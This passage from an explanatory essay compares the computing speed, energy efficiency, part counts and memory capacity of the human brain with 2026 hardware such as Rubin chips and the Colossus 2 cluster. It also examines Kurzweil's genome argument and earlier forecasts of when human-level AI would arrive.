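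1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site holds, it works from satellite photographs. Analysts count the fans on the cooling equipment, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, convert that into electrical power, and calculate how many chips of the most likely type that power could run. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size is very small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

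Colossus 2 may not count as one computer. Epoch AI counts buildings within about ten kilometres of each other as one data centre, even if no network connects them, and several customers may share a site.

The figure also goes out of date quickly. In mid-November, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Colossus 2 at about 14 times the 81,000 H100-equivalents of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, or roughly 1.1 million. The later count is 30% higher. The record was 80,000 in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds it has doubled every seven months since.

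### Numerical precision

These speeds don't all measure the same operation. A 64-bit floating point number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, and an 8-bit one holds about one. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can process many more of them per second. The table compares a single Rubin chip's speeds at different number lengths, as listed by Tom's Hardware, with a brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

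| Number format | Rubin's peak, operations per second | Capacity gap at 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.02 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 0.06 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.25 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 30 |

The same chip is 50 times faster than the brain or 30 times slower, depending on the row. At 32 bits it is only about a quarter faster than the gaming card. The length of the numbers explains only part of the difference, since Rubin handles 8-bit integers 70 times more slowly than 8-bit floating point numbers. NVIDIA evidently gave most of the chip's circuitry to the formats that AI companies use most.

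"With sparsity" means the count includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A program benefits only if its numbers contain zeros in the right pattern. The H100's advertised 8-bit speed includes sparsity, and Epoch AI halves that figure because, as far as the group knows, most frontier training runs don't use the feature.

The right number format depends on how someone arrived at the brain figure. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be adequate for synaptic events, so it seems fair to divide an estimate based on a synapse count by an 8-bit speed. Programs that calculate ion currents usually need 32 or 64 bits. Dividing the Hodgkin–Huxley figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by Rubin's 8-bit speed gives a gap of a factor of 6, while dividing it by the 64-bit speed gives 3,000.

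Precision also explains most of the difference between the supercomputer and the AI cluster. Colossus 2's speed, measured with 8-bit numbers, is 1,300 times LineShine's, measured with 64-bit numbers. Rubin is 530 times as fast at 8 bits as at 64. If the chips in Colossus 2 had the same ratio, the cluster's 64-bit peak would be about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, only twice LineShine's.

Even which supercomputer is fastest depends on the number format. TOP500 also reports a test that allows most of the arithmetic to use shorter numbers. El Capitan, second in the main ranking, ranks first on this test with 16.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. LineShine, which has no special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, ranks fourth with 7.92 × 10¹⁸.

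### Peak speed and achieved speed

LineShine would reach its peak of 2.736 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if every arithmetic unit were busy on every cycle. It scored 80% of that on the official test, which solves an enormous system of linear equations. This task suits the machine because it can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory.

TOP500 also publishes results from a less favourable test, which uses memory more like many scientific programs do. LineShine leads on this test too, but with only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1% of its score in the main ranking. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's speed in the main ranking but 92% of its speed on this test.

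The simulation of a human brain on LineShine sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, almost exactly the speed of the less favourable test. The match may be partly a coincidence, but both programs spend much of their time waiting for data. 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is probably a better estimate of LineShine's speed when simulating a brain neuron by neuron than 2 × 10¹⁸.

AI workloads lose speed in similar ways. Sharma assumes they sustain 10¹² operations per joule after accounting for data movement, cooling and idle time, which is roughly a tenth of the 8-bit peak he gives for Rubin.

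### The capacity gap for each machine

The next table shows three figures for the brain, each divided by the speed of each machine. The lowest and highest brain figures are the ends of Carlsmith's range, and 10¹⁵ is his headline estimate. LineShine's speed is its official 64-bit score. The speeds of the other three modern machines are peak speeds, at 32 bits for the graphics card and 8 bits for the Rubin and Colossus 2.

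| Machine | Operations per second | Gap at 10¹³ | Gap at 10¹⁵ | Gap at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10, 1976 | 10⁶ | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Personal computer, 1999 | 10⁹ | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rubin | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 6 |
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00003 |

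Kurzweil's million-fold figure is exactly right for a 1999 personal computer if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is partly luck, because his own estimate for the brain was 20 times higher.

No modern machine in the table is close to a million times slower than the brain. The largest shortfall is the gaming card's, which is 1,000 times slower if the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵, Colossus 2 performs 2.9 million times as many operations per second as the brain.

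Using achieved speeds would change some of these results. At 10¹⁷, LineShine's score on the less favourable test makes the supercomputer 4.5 times slower than the brain instead of 22 times faster. That changes the gap by two orders of magnitude, but a million-fold gap at 10¹⁷ would require a change of more than seven.

Kurzweil also compared all human brains with all computers, and that gap is still large. Sharma estimated the AI computing in the world's data centres in 2024 at 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s. He started from their electricity use, about 415 terawatt-hours that year, and assumed that AI accounted for 5% to 30% of it. There are about 8.1 billion people, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each,

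8.1 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s,

which is 700 to 4,500 times the machines' total. At 10¹⁷ the ratio is 70,000 to 450,000, within sight of a million. The estimate leaves out phones and home computers, which would narrow the gap, but it also applies the efficiency of 2026 hardware to the electricity of 2024, which makes the machines look better than they were. Colossus 2 alone now has a peak speed inside Sharma's range for the whole world two years earlier.

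### What would make the gap a million today

Conversely, multiplying a machine's speed by a million gives how fast the brain would have to be for the popular claim to be true of that machine.

| Machine | Brain figure needed, operations per second | Published estimates nearby |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10, 1976 | 10¹² | Freitas's count of synaptic events |
| Personal computer, 1999 | 10¹⁵ | Tegmark's estimate and Carlsmith's headline figure |
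| GeForce RTX 5090 | 10²⁰ | Between Kurzweil's allowance for dendrites (10¹⁹) and Dettmers's estimate (10²¹) |
| Rubin | 1.75 × 10²² | The roadmap's figure for electrophysiology (10²²) |
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Carlsmith's tentative figure for very detailed cortical cells (10²⁴) |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ | The roadmap's figure for protein complexes (10²⁷) |

For every modern machine, some published estimate of the brain supports the million-fold claim, so the claim isn't absurd for any of them. But nearly all of those estimates are for models of dendrites, ion currents or molecules. Counting synaptic events gives at most 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. Of the methods that don't model neurons in detail, only the extrapolation from deep networks that imitate the retina reaches 10²⁰, and only at the top of its range.

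For the Rubin, LineShine and Colossus 2, the brain figure needed for a million-fold gap is also above the energy ceiling of roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations per second, so it could describe a *simulation* of the brain but not the brain itself.

A slower computer could also produce a million-fold gap. It would perform a billion operations per second if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or ten million if the brain performs 10¹³. Billions of such computers still exist, in household appliances for instance, but people usually mean faster machines when they discuss the state of computing in 2026.

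### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil measured progress by how much computing power $1,000 could buy, so a very large budget couldn't determine the answer. The gaming card delivers about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 of its launch price, excluding the rest of the computer. With a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the gap is a factor of 20.

A share of Colossus 2 is not much better value. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips, the buildings and the land. Epoch AI gives Colossus 2 a capacity of 1,246 megawatts, so by that rule it cost about $47 billion, and $1,000 of it supplies

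(2.9 × 10²¹ ÷ 47 × 10⁹) × 1,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

The gap for $1,000 is then 16 instead of 20. The cluster's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, while the gaming card's is for 32-bit. Almost all of the difference between the two in the earlier tables comes from their budgets. For a $1,000 machine to be a million times weaker than the brain, the brain would need at least 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is still far outside the range that synapse counts support.

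### Energy efficiency

One also hears that the brain is a million times more energy-efficient than a computer. This is a different claim, and a machine can exceed the brain's total speed and still use far more energy per operation. The comparison needs operations per joule. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, its efficiency is

10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

LineShine performs 5.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule at 64 bits, according to TOP500. The most efficient supercomputer on the June list, a small French system called KAIROS, performs only 40% more per joule. Dividing Colossus 2's peak speed by its power capacity gives 2.3 × 10¹² operations per joule. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips and an 8-bit peak of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 7 × 10¹² operations per joule.

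| Machine | Operations per joule | Brain's advantage at 10¹³ | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, 64-bit | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| GeForce RTX 5090, 32-bit | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 3 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit | 2.3 × 10¹² | 0.2 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Rubin site, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 0.07 | 7 | 700 |

These ratios are also the capacity gaps for a machine limited to the brain's 20 watts. For example, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the share of the Rubin site that runs on 20 watts is seven times slower than the brain.

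None of the entries reaches a million. The brain would have to perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be a million times more efficient than LineShine, and 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to be a million times more efficient than the Rubin site. The million-fold claim is therefore somewhat too high for 64-bit supercomputers, even with a generous estimate for the brain, and much too high for AI hardware.

Sharma reaches a similar conclusion from sustained speeds. With 10¹² operations per joule for AI hardware and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient. He adds that the brain outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at pattern recognition. This doesn't quite follow, because his inputs imply 1,000 to 100,000 watts, and he equates the brain's estimated operations with the machine's without testing both on a task. He also writes that a decade of hardware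 progress has not changed which of the two is more efficient. That is true for his range of brain figures, but if the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, AI machines are already more efficient at peak speed.

The million-fold figure probably comes from comparing power alone. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and a brain about 20 watts, a ratio of 2.1 million. That ratio would measure relative efficiency only if both did the same amount of work. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, LineShine does 2,200 times as much arithmetic, which reduces the brain's efficiency advantage to a factor of about 1,000.

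There is one job for which a million is actually too low. The 2024 whole-brain simulation used 14,012 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. If each GPU drew 300 watts, a plausible figure for such chips, the machine used

14,012 × 300 × 65 ≈ 270 million joules

for each simulated second at its fastest, and about 500 million at its slowest. A brain uses 20. The brain is therefore at least 14 million times more efficient at being a brain than those GPUs were at simulating one, and the simulation left out most of the biology.

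The same reasoning makes the brain look very inefficient at arithmetic. A person with pencil and paper can do perhaps one operation every hundred seconds, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ operations per joule. The Rubin site is more than 10¹⁶ times as efficient at this task. There is no obvious reason to treat either comparison as the single measure of how efficient brains and computers are.

### Why equal speed doesn't mean equal ability

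If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one Rubin chip has 17 times the arithmetic speed it needs. Keeping the arithmetic units supplied with data is another matter. The chip can read 2.2 × 10¹³ bytes per second from its memory. To reach its 8-bit peak, it has to use every byte about 800 times:

1.75 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 800.

An artificial neural network typically performs only two operations with each stored weight per input. A company running a chatbot can get around this by handling hundreds of requests together, so that the chip reads a weight once and applies it to all of them. A brain has one body to control and one stream of experience. A program that did the same, and had to fetch each one-byte weight every time it used it, could perform only

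2 × 2.2 × 10¹³ = 4.4 × 10¹³ operations per second,

and the chip would go from 17 times faster than the brain to 23 times slower. A model that does more arithmetic per synapse would lose less. Engineers are well aware of the problem. Sharma attributes much of Rubin's claimed efficiency gain over its predecessor to faster movement of data, since its power consumption rose along with its arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth went from about 8 to 22 terabytes per second.

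Software matters at least as much. When a training run finishes, the company has a better model to run, but its data centre has the same chips and the same FLOP/s as the day before. G doesn't change, because it includes nothing about the program.

Nor does a machine with the brain's speed get the brain's learning for free. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 6.3 × 10²³ operations while a person grows up. At its peak speed, Colossus 2 could do that many in

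6.3 × 10²³ ÷ 2.9 × 10²¹ ≈ 220 seconds,

or under four minutes. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain it would take six hours. AI companies train their leading models for weeks at a time on clusters of this general kind, so they are spending far more arithmetic than a childhood contains, at least on these estimates. Some of the difference may be a debt to evolution, which gave the brain a structure that already suits the world before it learns anything. The rest presumably reflects how people and machines learn, and what they learn from.

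## Complexity measured by parts, memory and design

If "simpler" means having fewer parts, the million-fold claim was about right for the PDP-10. Moravec estimated that it had perhaps 100,000 switching components, and the brain has 860,000 times as many neurons. But NVIDIA's Rubin chip now has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), or about four for every neuron in the brain.

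### Transistors and synapses

The brain is ahead again if we count synapses. It has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, or 300 to 3,000 for every transistor on the Rubin processor. But each Rubin also comes with memory chips, which have another 2.5 trillion transistors according to Wccftech. Including them seems fair, because synapses store information too, and it reduces the ratio to between 35 and 350.

NVIDIA also sells Rubins in racks of 72. A rack has 220 trillion transistors, which is within the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. About 180 trillion of the transistors must be in the memory chips.

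A data centre has far more. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) listed 201,600 of NVIDIA's B300 chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The B300 is an older chip with 208 billion transistors, so the site has

201,600 × 208 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ transistors

before counting any memory. That is 40 to 400 times the number of synapses in a brain.

These ratios are less meaningful because a transistor and a synapse do different jobs. A transistor is a switch, while a synapse stores its strength and applies it to signals in the same place. In a computer's main memory, each bit takes one transistor and a capacitor, so storing the strength of one synapse to five bits of precision takes five transistors. Multiplying a signal by that strength takes hundreds or thousands more, although a chip can reuse the same multiplier for billions of stored values.

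Synapses, however, are very slow. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil estimated that the brain's connections were at least ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of the day. A typical synapse receives about one spike per second or fewer, while a transistor in a modern processor can switch more than a billion times per second. A count of parts ignores speed, so it is a poor guide to which system can do more.

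### Synapses and parameters

The parameters of an artificial neural network are a closer match for synapses, because training adjusts them in somewhat the way experience adjusts a brain. In *Hostages*, an essay on AI's effect on mathematics, Mordecki (2026) puts the largest current networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters. The brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many synapses. The true gap may be smaller, because the companies with the strongest models mostly keep the models' sizes secret.

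A parameter and a synapse seem to store similar amounts of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings of symbols. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. With more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The models had at most 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with a trillion is a guess.

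A parameter can do more than a synapse in some ways. An image-recognition network can apply one small set of parameters to every patch of a picture, whereas the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each patch. But a synapse's effect depends on which spikes arrived just before and on its position on the dendrite. Synapses also keep changing throughout life, while a company usually fixes a model's parameters before releasing it.

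The amount of training differs even more. Mordecki estimates that the largest networks train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. A trillion-parameter model therefore gets about ten words per parameter, while a brain gets one word for every 100,000 to 10 million synapses. People also learn from much besides words. Even so, experience probably could not set every synapse precisely, and some of the brain's extra adjustable values may be spare or duplicated capacity.

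### Storage in synapses

The best-known measurement of how much a synapse can store comes from a natural experiment. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for places in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, where one axon formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same spikes and belonged to the same cell, so if experience sets synaptic strength precisely, they should have ended up equally strong.

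The researchers used the volume of the spine head, the bulb on which the synapse sits, as a measure of strength. In 17 pairs from three rats, the two volumes were nearly the same, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of the mean. Across all the spines in the sample, volumes varied by a factor of 60. If each size is about 17% larger than the one before, an observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, and 26 sizes fit into the range. A synapse with 26 possible strengths stores

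log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

The number of sizes depends a little on the accuracy threshold. When Bartol and colleagues required 76% accuracy, they got 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues later sorted the spines into bins that don't overlap and found 24 sizes. These would store 4.59 bits if all were equally common and 4.1 bits at the frequencies in the sample.

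*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) gives a lower estimate of 2 to 3 bits per spine, based on volume and surface area. It uses published measurements from several mammals, including humans. Spine length gave 4 to 5 bits, but length may not store anything useful. In the rat pairs, spine neck lengths did not match well, although the two synapses in each pair had the same history.

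With 4.7 bits per synapse, the whole brain could store

10¹⁴ × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits to 10¹⁵ × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 59 to 590 terabytes. That is 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes of memory attached to one Rubin, but only 3 to 28 times the total for a rack of 72.

The choice of which neurons to connect can also store information. *Cellular computation and cognition* considers 10¹⁰ cortical neurons that can each form or withdraw synapses on ten others. Each possible connection is either present or absent, so this adds 10¹¹ bits, which is small compared with the total for synaptic strengths. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows 5 to 10 bits per synapse for strength and wiring together, then divides by ten because the brain probably stores things redundantly, leaving about one bit per synapse.

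### What people remember

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist behind the energy limit) estimated how much people actually remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests, such as multiple-choice questions, that could detect even vague memories. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses. He then divided the amount of information remembered by the time spent learning it.

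The answer was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. A person who lives 70 years is awake for roughly 1.5 × 10⁹ seconds, so at that rate a lifetime of learning comes to about

2 × 1.5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ bits,

or under 400 megabytes. Merkle gives Landauer's total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits. Measured against 10⁹, the synapses have 470,000 to 4.7 million times as much room. So there is a million-fold gap here after all, but it is between two estimates of the same brain's memory.

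Much of this difference arises because the two methods measure different things. Landauer's tests cover facts and impressions that people can report, but not skills such as riding a bicycle or the knowledge people already need to recognise a face or follow a sentence. Subtracting the scores of people who hadn't seen the material removes this background knowledge almost by design. Landauer (1988) stated this limitation in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

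A brain also can't use all the storage its synapses have. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could read by inspecting a synapse from what a network of neurons can retrieve. The difference could be large, because synapses often randomly fail to transmit signals. Bartol and colleagues calculated that averaging out this randomness to the precision they measured would take about 145 to 1,300 spikes, or 2 to 22 minutes at one spike per second.

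New memories can also overwrite old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* finds that, in a model with two-valued synapses, the information stored grows only with the square root of the number of synapses once there are many. A hundred times as many synapses would store ten times as much information.

Nobody has shown that these effects add up to a factor of a million. But a brain would have to store more than 200,000 bits every second to fill even 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in 70 years. Landauer's figure is probably much too low for everything a brain learns, and the synaptic figure is probably too high for what it can use.

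A language model with a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. That is more than 1,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person, but the synaptic estimate is 130 to 1,300 times larger than the model's capacity.

### Kurzweil's genome argument

A system with an enormous number of parts can still have a short design. Kurzweil argued that the brain is like this, because the genome helps to build the brain and is fairly small. It has 3 billion base pairs, each one of four chemical letters, so it contains

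3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

which Kurzweil gives as 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. In the version that became famous in 2010, he compressed the genome to 50 million bytes and assigned half to the brain. The result was 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. In his reply to Lanier, he had put the useful part of the whole genome at 23 million bytes, which he said was less than Microsoft Word.

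The compression is doubtful because copies of a sequence like Alu have drifted apart over millions of years, and ordinary lossless compression doesn't shrink human DNA by anything close to a factor of 16. The figure is easier to defend as a guess about how much of the genome affects how the body works. If a tenth does, that is 75 million bytes. The argument doesn't depend on the compression, since even the full 750 million bytes is about 80,000 times smaller than the lowest estimate of synaptic storage at 4.7 bits per synapse.

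Kurzweil (2007) compared the genome to the formula for the Mandelbrot set, which is only a few symbols long but produces an endlessly detailed picture. He thought the design of the cerebellum, for example, took only tens of thousands of bytes, enough to describe a module with four types of neuron, repeat it ten billion times and allow some random variation. Learning then fills the structure with meaningful information. He called the design of the brain "a billion times simpler" than the mature brain. His own figures, thousands of trillions of bytes for the brain and 50 to 100 million for the genome, give a smaller ratio of between ten million and a few hundred million.

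*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, reaches a similar ratio by counting only the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. It allows 125 million bits for the differences that affect the brain and 70 quadrillion bits for a rough description of all the brain's connections, about half a billion times as many. But the 125 million bits leave out the design that human and chimpanzee brains share.

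The appendix also describes an experiment that supports a compact design. Researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed a disorderly version of the map that visual cortex uses to detect the orientation of lines, and the ferrets could respond to light in simple tests. If different parts of the cortex follow common rules, the genome doesn't have to specify each part separately.

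### The objections of Myers and Novella

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist P. Z. Myers responded to a press report of Kurzweil's 2010 talk. Myers objected that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the brain's design, and that the brain develops through interactions among billions of cells. One example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists couldn't infer from the sequence how RHEB affects other proteins and had to discover this by experiment.

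Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment".

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that measuring a seed doesn't set an upper limit on the complexity of what grows from it. Counting the transistors in a processor, for example, doesn't reveal how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. Myers also rejected the idea that the cortex is made of identical modules. It repeats similar elements, but each pyramidal neuron has its own shape and connections, and the genome doesn't specify those differences.

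The processor example is weaker than it looks, because the games come from programmers outside the chip. If nothing came from outside, a description of the seed and the rules of growth would also describe the result, apart from random variation. Myers was right that a short genome doesn't make a brain easy to understand or simulate. But Kurzweil's limit is on description length, and whether it holds depends on how much information enters during development.

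The neurologist Steven Novella pressed this point in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. He agreed that the brain has repeated modules and expected people to reverse-engineer it eventually. But he argued that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and binocular depth perception develops only through using both eyes. Each copy of a module also connects to the rest of the brain in its own way. Novella thought that Kurzweil's argument might work for the primary visual cortex, where the neurons form an orderly grid, but not for regions involved in abstract thought.

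This is the best objection, though it may not add much to the length of a generic design. Children develop normal vision in deserts, forests and cities, which suggests that the visual cortex needs stimulation more than any particular data. An adult's knowledge of a language or a city, however, comes almost entirely from outside, and the genome sets no useful limit on its size. Kurzweil's tens of millions of bytes are therefore plausible as the length of a design for a system that can learn as a child does, provided that a cell is available to read the genome, but they don't measure what an adult brain contains.

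A short design can also be very hard to find. A file of 25 million bytes can have 2^200,000,000 different contents, and almost none of them would build a brain.

### How both of Kurzweil's claims can be true

Kurzweil called computers a million times simpler than the brain, but also thought the brain's design was smaller than a word processor. These claims are compatible because the first was mainly about processing capacity and the second about description length. Repeating a module ten billion times multiplies the number of operations per second by ten billion, but specifying the number of copies takes only 34 bits. A machine could therefore be a million times slower than a brain and still run software with a longer description than the brain's design.

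They would conflict if "simpler" meant "having a shorter design" in both. The version in his November 2000 talk comes close to that meaning, but he could still have been comparing machines with a mature brain that had been learning for years.

Language models also combine a short design with a large result. A programmer can define one and its training procedure in a few hundred lines of code, or roughly 10,000 bytes at Kurzweil's 25 bytes per line. By that count, the brain's design is 2,500 times longer. But the program also relies on software libraries and chips that took enormous effort to design, much as the genome relies on a living cell.

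The table gives the gap under each measure. None of the comparisons reaches a million in either direction.

| Measure | Brain | Machine in 2026 | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and transistors | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹¹, Rubin processor | Machine, 4 times |
| Synapses and transistors, one chip | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹², Rubin with its memory | Brain, 35 to 350 times |
| Synapses and transistors, one rack | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴, 72 Rubins | Between machine, 2 times, and brain, 5 times |
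| Synapses and transistors, data centre | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁶, Abilene without memory | Machine, 40 to 400 times |
| Adjustable values | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters | Brain, 100 to 10,000 times |
| Storage capacity | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits | 3.6 × 10¹² bits, trillion-parameter model | Brain, 130 to 1,300 times |
| Information a person can recall | 1 to 3 × 10⁹ bits | 3.6 × 10¹² bits, same model | Machine, 1,200 to 3,600 times |
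| Length of design, language model | 2.5 × 10⁷ bytes | About 10⁴ bytes | Brain, 2,500 times |
| Length of design, word processor | 2.5 × 10⁷ bytes | More than that, according to Kurzweil | Machine |

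## From the gap to dates for human-level AI

A capacity gap becomes a forecast once someone assumes how fast computers improve. If the speed that a fixed sum of money buys doubles every d years, closing the gap takes

years = log₂(G) × d.

A million is about 2²⁰, so closing a million-fold gap takes 20 doublings. That means 20 years if speed doubles every 12 months, 30 years at 18 months, 40 at two years and 50 at two and a half. A gap ten times larger adds only 3.3 doublings, so the date depends less on the estimate for the brain than one might expect. It depends heavily on the doubling time, on which forecasters have disagreed by a factor of three, and on how much money they assume someone will spend.

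### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1976 Moravec plotted transistor prices since 1950 and found that the cost of an electronic function fell tenfold every five years, so a dollar bought twice as much every 18 months. At that rate a million-fold gap would have closed around 2006, but he forecast that it would close in about ten years. A million dollars could already buy a thousand small computers, which covered the first factor of 1,000. For the other 1,000, he expected mass production of microprocessors to cut prices a hundredfold in five years, and the usual trend to cut them tenfold in the next five. At the usual rate, this second factor would have taken 15 years.

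Moravec later recalled that his first write-up, in 1974, had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars over about ten years. No such project appeared, and his predicted date for human-level AI kept getting later. By the late 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in about 2030. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which adds ten years at 18 months per doubling. Shrinking the budget from, say, $3 billion to $1,000 adds another 32 years, so the smaller budget accounts for most of the delay.

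He had a reason for waiting for cheap machines. The supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his brain figure, but Moravec thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do the work of one person. He predicted that suitable hardware would reach home computers before 2030. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called the PCs of 1999 "a millionfold too weak" for the brain's job. Doubling every 12 months, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, would close that gap in 2019, and doubling every 18 months would close it in 2029. (A PC of 1,000 MIPS would have been only 100,000 times too weak by his figures, which brings the dates forward to 2016 and 2024.)

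Kurzweil was more optimistic about hardware, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times higher. In the 1999 discussion with Malone, he expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010 and a $1,000 PC to do so by around 2019. Starting from 1,000 MIPS, the PC would have had to double in speed every ten months for twenty years. The formula he published in 2001 predicts slightly slower growth and reaches the same figure in late 2023. He gave 2029 as the date for machines with the flexibility of human intelligence, and expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a thousand brains by then.

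### What an error of a million costs

In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that this hardly mattered, because an error of a factor of a thousand would delay human-level AI by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

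Dividing those years by the number of doublings gives the rate he had in mind:

9 ÷ 10 = 0.90, 17 ÷ 20 = 0.85 and 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 years per doubling,

or between ten and eleven months. No hardware trend had been that fast for long. Kurzweil believed that growth was itself speeding up, and his 2001 formula gives similar delays of 8.5, 16 and 23 years if the clock starts when a PC reaches his original brain figure.

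Prices have improved more slowly since then. A thousand dollars bought about 10⁹ operations per second in 1999 and, counting only the graphics card, 5 × 10¹³ in 2025. That is a 50,000-fold increase in 26 years, or a doubling every 20 months. Even this rate overstates the trend, because the 1999 figure is for a general-purpose processor and the 2025 figure is for a chip built for arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, discussed below, assumed a doubling every two and a half years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, starts with hardware efficiency growing 27.5% a year, which doubles it in about 2.9 years.

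| Error in the brain figure | Kurzweil's reply | Doubling every 20 months | Every 2.5 years | Every 2.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
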